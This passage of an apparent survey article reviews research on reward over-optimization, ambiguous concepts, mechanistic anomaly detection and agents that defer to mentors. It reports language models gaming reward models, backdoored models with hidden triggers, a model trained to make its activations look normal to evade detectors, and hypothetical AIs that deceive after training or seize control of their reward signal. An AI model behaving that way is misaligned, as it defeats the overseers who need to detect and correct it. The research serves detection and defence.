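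They first tested best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. With the pessimistic rules, they saw no over-optimization up to n = 12,500. Using the mean reward did lead to over-optimization when the labels were noisy. At the largest n, ensembles improved the gold score over single reward models by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

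They then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the language model itself over thousands of small updates. The pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for straying from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They fine-tuned five separately pretrained language models five times each, producing 25 reward models. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but models with different pretraining often disagreed about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles with varied pretraining therefore protected better than ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n sampling on a summarization task,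 responses chosen using varied-pretraining ensembles beat the original model's responses 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for ensembles that varied only in fine-tuning and 85 percent for a single reward model.

Under reinforcement learning, however, the language models found ways to raise the reward that worked on every member of the ensemble:

- A chat assistant put about half of its answers in the form of lists, although only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data had that form.
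- Summaries doubled in length, and a measure of how much they copied from the source doubled too.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The model used to judge the results can share these errors. Over-optimization appeared smaller when the judge was a large reward model trained on the same preferences than when it was a separate language model that had not been trained on them. Coste and colleagues judged their ensembles with the gold model that had labelled the training data, which may partly explain their better results.

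Later work has reduced the computation that ensembles require. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives a single network three output layers and finds that this performs about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes in its survey of such methods that a single reward model can still have systematic biases after it is improved.

Other recent methods build uncertainty into the training of the language model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty with ensembles or by prompting a language model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a probability distribution instead of one score. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends pessimism to a method that trains on preferences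 without a separate reward model. Its example has two actions, one with a slightly higher estimated reward and far more uncertainty. If the estimates are 5.1 ± 3 and 5.0 ± 0.2, ordinary training chooses the first action, while a method that compares the lower ends, 2.1 and 4.8, chooses the second.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to estimate how unreliable each reward is, and adjusts that reward's influence on training accordingly. It reports less exploitation of the reward model on three collections of preference data. But training changes the language model's responses, which can break the exchangeability that the usual conformal guarantee depends on. None of these methods removes the difficulty that Eisenstein and colleagues identified, because pessimism only helps where the estimated uncertainty is high.

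### A strict filter for injuries

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a deliberately strict filter for a language model that continued snippets of fiction. The filter was a classifier that had to reject any continuation in which someone was injured. The researchers set its threshold to accept only continuations with a very low estimated risk of injury. The model could generate another continuation after a rejection, and the strict threshold did little harm to the quality of the stories.

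The filter rejected some harmless text as a result. In one case a character had already cut himself, and the continuation said only that it didn't hurt and that practice went on. In another, something had cut the narrator's face, and the continuation described a cracked mirror. All four versions of the classifier made these mistakes, so false alarms can be as widely shared among classifiers as errors are in a reward ensemble.

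On ordinary snippets, injuries very rarely got past the classifier. The team then had people search for exceptions, sometimes with a tool that suggested edits, and they kept finding them. After the classifier was trained on these examples, people took longer to find new ones but still found them, and performance on ordinary snippets stayed about the same. Tests on ordinary snippets alone would therefore not have shown the weakness or the improvement.

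### How the danger grows with the search

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) analyze a program that draws N candidates, scores them with a model, and picks the one with the highest score. Even if the model's errors average out to zero, the winner's score tends to be too high, because overestimated candidates are more likely to win. They prove that for well-behaved errors of typical size σ, this bias can grow in proportion to σ√(ln N), but no faster. If all the candidates are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's score is too high by about 2.5σ on average with 100 candidates, 3.9σ with 10,000 and 4.9σ with a million.

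Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the model badly overestimates one candidate in 100,000. The chance that a pool of N candidates contains one of these is at most N/100,000, so a search through 100 candidates avoids them with a probability of at least 99.9 percent. With the same model, the guarantee falls to 90 percent for 10,000 candidates and disappears for 100,000.

Ma and Zhao prove that a model can predict scores almost perfectly overall and still pick the worst possible candidate. They recommend testing the whole procedure instead, by drawing a new pool of candidates, letting the model choose one, and checking only that choice. As in selective classification, 300 passes in a row put the failure rate below 1 percent with about 95 percent confidence. Checking randomly chosen candidates could require on the order of a million tests for a similar guarantee when each pool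 holds 10,000. In their experiments with 432 trained models, a test of this kind had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the quality of the eventual choices when it had enough measurements. For a standard measure of accuracy, the correlation was as low as 0.33.

Such a test requires someone who can recognize a failure, and its result no longer holds if the model or the source of candidates changes, or if the search gets stronger. A search that follows the model's gradient or trains against its score can move step by step toward strange inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. Coste and colleagues' pessimistic ensembles held up when used to choose among 12,500 sampled responses, but the language model learned to exploit them during 3,000 steps of PPO.

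## Ambiguity inside neural networks: rival readings and unusual causes

A learner could avoid some edge cases by detecting that its training examples fit more than one concept, then asking people which one they meant. Taylor and colleagues call this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. A learner that keeps a whole version space detects the ambiguity automatically, because the remaining rules give different answers. Training an ordinary neural network produces one set of weights, and therefore one interpretation of the data. If the network has learned brightness instead of tank type, it has no other rule to compare against, and it may confidently label a Soviet tank under cloud "American".

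Researchers have tried to provide the missing warning by training several networks on rival readings and by checking whether a single network reached its answer in the usual way.

### The tank classifier that probably never existed

The tank story is probably an urban legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of it that contradict one another on almost every point. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the network responds to clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. One person remembers hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network. Nobody cites an original report, and the references usually lead back to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which calls the story a legend.

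The story probably began with a question at a conference in the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about a network that detected tanks. He objected that the picture with tanks was sunny and the one without them was cloudy, so the network might have learned only brightness. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. The talk may have described work at Philco-Ford on finding tanks in aerial photographs. That team's image processing removed overall brightness, so its system probably could not have made this mistake, but the US Army classified the final reports.

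Similar mistakes do happen. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, a paper on training rival classifiers, cites a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to recognize the drain and do badly on untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis. But such errors rarely ruin a classifier completely. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a 2011 experiment in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 percent on a different collection of photographs.

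### Why more questions may not help

A learner can query its user many times without detecting that it has learned the wrong concept. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* imagines a tank classifier that has learned to detect brightness instead of tanks. To locate the boundary more exactly, the classifier shows its user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user sees no tanks and answers "no" each time, so the classifier learns that only very bright pictures count as tanks. A person looking at the original photographs might instead have noticed that they could illustrate tanks, sunshine or brightness, and asked which was meant.

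One approach is to represent the doubt explicitly. Taylor and colleagues describe a Bayesian classifier with a variable L for how much light levels matter. If the training data don't determine L, the classifier becomes uncertain about any picture whose label depends on it. But someone has to include L, along with a variable for every other feature that might matter.

Arbital suggests blocking the concept a program has already learned and training it again to see whether it finds a different one. A commenter on the article doubted that this was the real difficulty, since a fairly sophisticated system could predict what people would say about an unusual picture. The problem would then be getting the system to act on that prediction. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what users want, cannot rely on having already solved this.

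### Networks that disagree on purpose

Training several networks independently rarely produces rival readings, because the networks tend to settle on the same simple feature. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train for disagreement directly. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, or *heads*, each a separate classifier. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the classifier.

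In their example, every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The unlabelled photographs also include cows on sand and camels on grass. DivDis minimizes

Σ error(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ),

where the first and last sums run over all heads and the middle one over all pairs. The first term makes every head fit the training labels. I is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs, meaning how much one answer reveals about the other.

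Rewarding heads only for giving opposite answers would not work, because two heads can use exactly the same feature and always give opposite answers. The table shows the difference when the four combinations of animal and background are equally common.

| What the two heads respond to in new photographs | Agreement | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the animal | 100% | 1 bit |
| One gives the animal, the other gives the opposite answer | 0% | 1 bit |
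| One gives the animal, the other goes by the background | 50% | 0 bits |

A head that labeled every new photograph a cow would also share no information with the others. The term R prevents this by penalizing heads whose overall mix of labels differs from an expected mix, such as the one in the training data.

DivDis then finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of them, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. One photograph of a cow in a desert could be enough to distinguish the head that classifies by animal from the head that classifies by background.

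Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, after removing every training picture of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary pair of independently trained networks reached 34.8 percent. Using extra labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0 percent, because both had learned much the same thing. DivDis reached 82.4 percent with two heads and 16 extra labels.

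The results were weaker where the training data already contained some exceptions. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, DivDis reached 55.0 percent accuracy on the worst group, while an existing method, JTT, reached 81.1 percent. But JTT needed group labels to tune its settings. When its developers tuned it by average accuracy alone in an earlier paper, it reached only 40.6 percent, while DivDis still reached 55.0 percent when Lee and colleagues tuned it that way.

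The preference for independent heads can also push training away from the right answer. If 90 percent of the new photographs still show cows on grass or camels on sand, a perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier agree on 90 percent of them. With equal numbers of cows and camels, the mutual information between their outputs is about 0.53 bits. The objective penalizes this pair, even though these are the two readings people would want to compare.

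### Concept extrapolation and the number of readings

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at the company Aligned AI, treats rival readings as part of a larger problem. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting a system's picture of the world. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending the old concept to the new situation. The old concept may have one clear successor, as when physicists extended the idea of energy to relativity, or it may have several. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warmth feels.

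His group's image test, HappyFaces, is a small version of the problem. In the training pictures, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces have "sad". The system then receives unlabelled pictures in which the words and expressions no longer match. It has to produce more than one interpretation of the original labels, including one based on the expression and one based on the text.

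CoinRun, a platform video game, poses the same problem for an agent that acts. If the coin is always at the right end of the level during training, "reach the coin" and "go right" earn identical rewards. They can earn different rewards only in a level where the coin is somewhere else. In the interview, Armstrong said his group aimed to extend its image work to reinforcement learning.

HappyFaces seems to have two readings only because people see two features in the pictures. Armstrong illustrates this with images of one handwritten digit above another, labeled "zero" if both are zeros and "one" if both are ones. People see an upper digit and a lower digit, but the upper left curve of either zero would also be enough to determine the label. He counts hundreds of such features.

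The number of rules that fit the training data can grow much faster than the number of features. With two features, animal and background, four rules fit the training photographs. A program could answer "cow" when the animal is a cow, when the background is grass, when both are true, or when either is true. With five yes-or-no features that always go together in training, the examples cover only 2 of the 32 possible combinations. The other 30 can have any labels, so about a billion (2^30) rules fit.

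The unlabelled data reduce this number by showing which features can appear without each other. If new pictures pair a whole zero with a whole one, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits. If they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features matter. However, an optimizer can create combinations that appear in no existing examples. Ordinary photographs of tools would not include the two-millimetre screwdriver, so heads trained to disagree about those photographs might all accept it.

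The intended reading may also be missing from the candidates. Suppose DivDis has two heads, one for background and one for brightness, and neither is related to the animal. On each photograph where the heads disagree, exactly one of them is right. Over 16 such photographs, the better head would get about 60 percent right by luck, and DivDis would select it. A designer who checked the score could see that something was wrong, but would still not have an animal classifier.

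Armstrong is more hopeful about systems with a good model of the world. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the reading that fits best may be "produce videos like these". He expects "make actual people happy" to be among the next simplest readings, far simpler than any involving stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he believes this strongly but has not proved it. His mathematical framework allows toy worlds in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails because there are too many options and a bad choice does too much harm.

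### A diamond that stays for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a method that does not require listing the rival readings. In its example, a model accurately predicts what several cameras will record in a vault that holds a diamond. People want to know whether the diamond will stay there, but if a robber replaces it with a fake or tampers with the cameras, the predicted pictures may look exactly the same as if it had stayed.

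ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, that starts with cases in which the diamond definitely stayed in the vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its ordinary outputs do not reveal it.) Researchers would find an explanation of how the model's internal calculations produce the picture of a diamond in these cases, then test whether the same explanation applies to a new case.

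A video of a diamond normally looks the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom copy would not fit the original explanation. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

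Yudkowsky wanted the burrito maker to draw its boundary around the causes of an image instead of the image itself. Mechanistic anomaly detection would do this without anyone having to describe the cause. It would accept the usual cause and treat any other as suspect, so people would not need to list every way to deceive a camera.

It also differs from novelty detection, which tests whether an input or its features look unusual. A model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. ARC gives an example from the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid in which small patterns called gliders move diagonally. During training, a sensor at (75, 75) detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after a sensor at (25, 25) does, because a single glider travels from one to the other. Later, two separate gliders might hit the sensors with the same timing, producing identical readings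 from a different cause.

The method still lacks an adequate definition of an explanation. ARC planned to formalize the idea, work out how to tell whether an explanation covers a new case, and then find explanations for large models. ARC thought there was a good chance the last step would be impossible.

It is also unclear how broadly to define the usual reason. A strict test would raise a false alarm if a guard moved the diamond into a new glass case, because light would reach the cameras by a slightly different route. A looser test could miss a real danger. ARC imagines a model whose goal is to produce paperclips and which makes honest predictions during training only because it needs to survive. Once in use, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. ARC hopes a detector could distinguish the honest calculation from the strategic one. But at a higher level, the same explanation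 covers both, because in each case the model gives whichever answer leads to more paperclips.

### Measuring unusual activations

Practical detectors replace the missing explanation with statistics about a network's *activations*, the numbers that it computes on the way to an answer. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d between a new case's activations x and their average μ over trusted cases:

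d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The matrix Σ describes how the trusted activations vary, so a deviation adds more to the distance in a direction where they vary little. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a deviation of 5 gives a distance of 5 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes an earlier set of tests that resembles the diamond problem. Roger and colleagues generated stories with questions about them, and gave each question a true answer and a "measurement" from a fallible method. A classifier could learn from trusted cases where the two agreed, and then had to find false measurements in other cases.

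Johnston and colleagues, working with the research group EleutherAI, used models that had learned to answer correctly when a question mentioned a character called Alice and to apply a particular faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They trained a detector only on Alice cases, then tested whether it could recognize Bob cases. In an earlier version, EleutherAI had achieved an average AUROC of 95 percent, where guessing gives 50, but a detector could succeed just by recognizing the name.

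The harder version used 16 names for each type of character. The trusted cases contained easy questions and four of the Alice-like names, while the test cases contained hard questions and names the detector had not seen. EleutherAI reported that the Mahalanobis distance achieved an average AUROC of 87 percent with the language model Mistral 7B. A method that could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test cases reached 94 percent.

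The detectors did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model, except on arithmetic. The table gives the AUROC for four tasks where both models had learned to answer differently for the two types of character.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 89% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
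| City populations | 91% | 99% | 49% | 58% |
| Sentiment of a text | 49% | 76% | 53% | 74% |

The best detector's results also overstate how well the method would work on a new task, because someone using it would not know in advance which detector and network layer to choose.

More sophisticated descriptions of the activations made little difference. Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance's performance across tasks and layers had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with that of two other activation-based detectors. They also tried *attribution patching*, which comes closer to examining causes because it estimates how much the answer would change if part of the network had different activations. It sometimes helped where activations alone did no better than chance, but EleutherAI found that none of these methods consistently beat the simpler ones.

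The distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob cases, relative to the activations' overall spread, predicted success better. The averages were closer together in Llama. EleutherAI concluded that models could develop abnormal behaviour that matters in practice but that its methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

### Testing which weights an answer depends on

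Another weakness of activation-based detectors is that someone can train a model to misbehave while keeping its activations close to normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore examine how a model's behaviour changes when its weights change.

They make many slightly altered copies of the network that still behave roughly as the original does on trusted cases. For each copy, they measure the loss on the trusted cases and on the new case, using the original network's answer as the label for the new case. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies.

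Suppose four altered copies of the network have losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. Their losses on an ordinary new picture of an aeroplane might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, which have a correlation of 1 with the trusted losses. Their losses on a picture that the network calls an aeroplane only because it contains a hidden trigger might be 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which have a correlation of 0 with the trusted losses. The detector averages each new case's correlations with the trusted cases and flags the case if the average is low.

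Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on *backdoors*, behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. On image networks, they scored each defence by

½ × (1 + reduction in attack success − loss of normal accuracy),

counting any change in the wrong direction as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 98 to 8 percent and costs 4 points of normal accuracy scores 0.93. That was also their best method's average when 5 percent of the training data contained the backdoor, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With only 0.1 percent, it scored 0.63 against 0.59. Some of this drop may come from weaker backdoors, which leave less for a defence to remove. The researchers also set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the best score, which a real defender could not do without knowing which inputs were attacks.

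The results on language models were stronger. In one test, a model gave a hostile answer whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.4 percent, compared with 98.2 percent for the new method. Another model had been trained to make its activations look normal. The best activation-based detector reached 91.0 percent on it, and the new method reached 100 percent.

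The paper also offers a theory of when detection should work. Changing some weights hardly affects normal answers, and a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should depend mostly on those weights. In the simplest case, normal answers depend only on a weight a and the backdoor only on a weight b. Independent changes to a and b then produce losses with zero correlation. In real networks the separation is only partial, and Keenan and colleagues derive conditions under which detection still works.

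This reasoning applies better to a backdoor added to a working model than to the diamond example. A model that has learned how light, cameras and robbers behave may use many of the same weights to predict a real picture and a faked one, so the losses on the two predictions could rise and fall together.

The method also takes more computation than checking activations, and it needs cases in which people trust the model's internal process as well as its answers. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that takes little computation, then theirs as a second check. They mention setting the threshold to flag, for instance, 5 percent of trusted cases. At that level, a system that handled 100,000 ordinary requests a day would produce about 5,000 false alarms if it used this detector alone.

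The model that hid its activations had not been trained to defeat this new detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to make the losses on triggered inputs rise and fall with those on normal ones. For this situation, ARC had proposed a stricter test in which the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to build the backdoor.

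## Agents that hand unfamiliar situations to a mentor

Detecting an unusual case helps little unless the system then responds safely. A classifier can withhold its label, but a robot halfway through an operation has to do something next, and some actions are irreversible. Several researchers have therefore studied agents that can hand a decision to a mentor, meaning a trusted person or policy that chooses the action instead.

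### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and cannot tell which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, and the agent takes the first action with probability p. Its expected reward per step is p if the first action leads to Heaven and 1 − p if it leads to Hell, so in at least one of these cases it is no more than a half. If the agent could also stay where it is for a small reward, it could avoid Hell, but only by giving up Heaven.

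Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assumption. Some, like those for Rmax, matter mainly when the agent can reach any state from any other. Others assume that the agent starts afresh after each episode. A third kind compares the agent only with the best it could still do from wherever it has ended up. An agent in Hell meets that standard whatever it does, because no action there is better than any other.

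In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, proved an early guarantee that needs none of these assumptions. She calls a state a trap if entering it does lasting damage to the agent's prospects, and notes that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. Her agent can instead delegate to a mentor. It has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behavior. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least some small probability of taking the best action in every state.

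The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still under consideration gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the mentor and observes what the mentor does. This is the unanimity test from the shelf example, applied to safety. The agent also drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so it has a small chance of dropping the true one.

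The agent can eventually do better than its mentor. A mentor who chooses at random among three safe routes takes the fastest only a third of the time, but the agent can learn which route is fastest and always take it. Kosoy measures performance by *regret*, which here means the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. If the agent plans over a period 10,000 times as long, the bound on its average regret falls by a factor of ten, while the bound on the number of delegations grows only by a factor of about ten. But both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses N, roughly as N^1.5, and the analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

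### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world-models, each of which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Their agent never has to see the same state twice. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a fixed fraction β.
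2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. It selects the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
5. It defers to the mentor if this amount exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

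Suppose a delivery robot has four world-models, with these expected rewards for its usual route and for a shortcut that nobody has tried:

| World-model | Probability | Usual route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 25% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 12% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 3% | 0.4 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers A, B and C, which cover 97 percent. The shortcut has a pessimistic value of 0.6 and the usual route 0.4, so the agent prefers the shortcut. With β = 0.98, it must also include D, which lowers the shortcut's value to zero, so it prefers the usual route. If the sampled mentor would earn 0.6 and the random margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent with β = 0.98 has a 10 percent chance of deferring.

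The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let μ be the true world-model and E some event, such as a particular kind of accident. Consider a copy of μ that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Until E happens, the observations fit both models equally well, so no evidence can make the copy less probable relative to μ. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the agent considers. Any policy that would immediately cause E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either prefers another policy or defers to the mentor.

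Let w be the initial probability of the true model and c the ratio of the copy's initial probability to w. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − β)/(cw).

If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, β must be at least 0.99999999999 to keep this below 1 percent. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can lower the required β, because the observations make the true model more probable. If they raise its probability to a half, β = 0.999995 is enough.

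To include the doctored copy among the world-models, the designers need only an upper limit on the computation required to recognize the accident, not a description of it. E may even be "taking an action that will probably kill everyone". However, the theorem covers only the first occurrence, so once the mentor has caused E, it does not rule out the agent causing E again. The same reasoning applies to harmless novelties, so a very pessimistic agent avoids many of those too.

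Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. The agent can also do better than copying the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns twice as much. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. These results apply only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes.

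The theorems also require the true environment to be among the world-models. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every model that a computer program could approximate, but then nobody can compute the probabilities. MIRI's objection to KWIK learning, that the universe is too large to fit inside a program, therefore applies here too, as a problem of computing power.

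In an Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2020), gives an informal reason for optimism. An agent running on a computer in Oxford might explain its rewards either by how satisfied its operators are or by which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that acts on the second explanation has a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both expects a low reward from doing so, because it would upset the operators. Cohen thinks pessimism could work this way at a much lower β than the theorem needs.

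Cohen is less sure that the agent would be useful if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes in a comment on the post that such an agent might always defer to its mentor. Cohen suggests one possible approximation, in which an adversary searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but predicts that the agent's plan will go badly. This search could miss the one model that matters, and Cohen acknowledges that practical approximations might lose the safety guarantee.

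### Asking when nothing similar has come up before

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace probabilities over world-models with a measure of similarity. Every step carries some chance of a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of its chances of getting through each step. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe on each step has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 steps. The agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, therefore has to approach zero as the run gets longer, whereas ordinary learning theory requires only that the average risk per step approach zero.

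The agent never observes these risks and learns only by asking the mentor. Let p(x, a) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe when the agent takes action a on input x, and let m(x) be the action that the mentor would take. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, meaning that for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|p(x, m(x)) − p(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The right-hand side is L times the distance between the inputs. If L is 0.02 and the inputs are half a unit apart, applying the mentor's action for one input to the other changes the chance of safety by at most one percentage point.

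This assumption alone is too weak. Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs from 0 to 1 into many short sections, each with one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one. Asking about one section gives no information about the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps with random inputs, and L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections untested, where it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would never cause one. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the run gets longer.

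In this construction, the mentor's choices follow no pattern that an agent could learn. A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. It is sufficient that the class is learnable in the mistake-bound model, or that it has finite VC dimension and there is a limit on how tightly an adversary can concentrate the inputs.

The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and asks the mentor for an action at random times. After each of these answers, it lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. At each step, it draws a policy according to the weights and finds the most similar past input on which the mentor took the action that policy recommends. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor; otherwise it takes the recommended action.

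The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk each one adds. Suppose L is 0.02 and the agent departs from the mentor's choice 50 times, each time within 0.01 of an input where the mentor chose the action the agent takes. These mistakes add at most 50 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 percent, to the total risk. In longer runs, the agent can use a smaller distance and still ask on a smaller share of steps, so the total added risk and the rate of questions both approach zero.

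### Irreversible worlds and the cost of dimension

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, so the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds ordinary rewards. The agent now moves through an environment with infinitely many states, some inescapable, and nobody resets it. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the mentor would have reached Heaven and the agent is in Hell, the agent loses reward relative to the mentor on every later step.

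The same algorithm works here unchanged. If the agent's actions rarely lead to different states than the mentor's would, the agent visits much the same states as the mentor. Suppose that over 10,000 steps, the agent's mistakes give it at most a 1 percent chance of leaving the mentor's path. Even if the agent then loses all the remaining reward, the expected loss is at most about 1 percent of the maximum. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn a high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment with irreversible mistakes. Unlike Kosoy's result, it does not require a finite number of states. But it guarantees only that the agent matches the mentor, while Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward.

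The guarantee weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe each state. With n numbers, the bounds on the number of questions and on lost reward both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, because the questions have to cover an n-dimensional space. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Numbers per state | Share of steps with a question in a million-step run | Length of run needed to bring this down to 10% |
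|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^4 steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 steps |

Starting with a set of recorded mentor decisions might help considerably, since the agent would not have to cover the whole space by asking.

The method also depends on how the agent measures similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres across and the other 3.1. Treating them alike is sensible if the risk of cancer changes gradually with size. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, they should count as very different, and a measure based only on size would mislead the agent. The agent needs accurate distances to past cases, though it does not need to know L or understand the description of each state. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Research on open-set recognition has not produced one, and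 a network that mistakes dogs for cats would not ask for help with its first dog. Plaut and colleagues conclude that the algorithm "is not ready for practical usage".

### Experiments with agents that ask

Earlier experiments used rougher signals of when to ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, review several in which a program learned to imitate a demonstrator. Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a second model to predict a driving imitator's errors, and the imitator asked for help when the predicted error was high. Menda and colleagues (2019) handed control to the demonstrator when the members of an ensemble disagreed enough, and found that this made the imitator more robust. Hoque and colleagues (2021) noted that people often prefer a few long interruptions to many short ones, so their imitator starts asking when its predicted error exceeds one threshold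 and continues until it falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but interrupts less often. All these experiments used environments that restart, so a driving program could try again after a crash.

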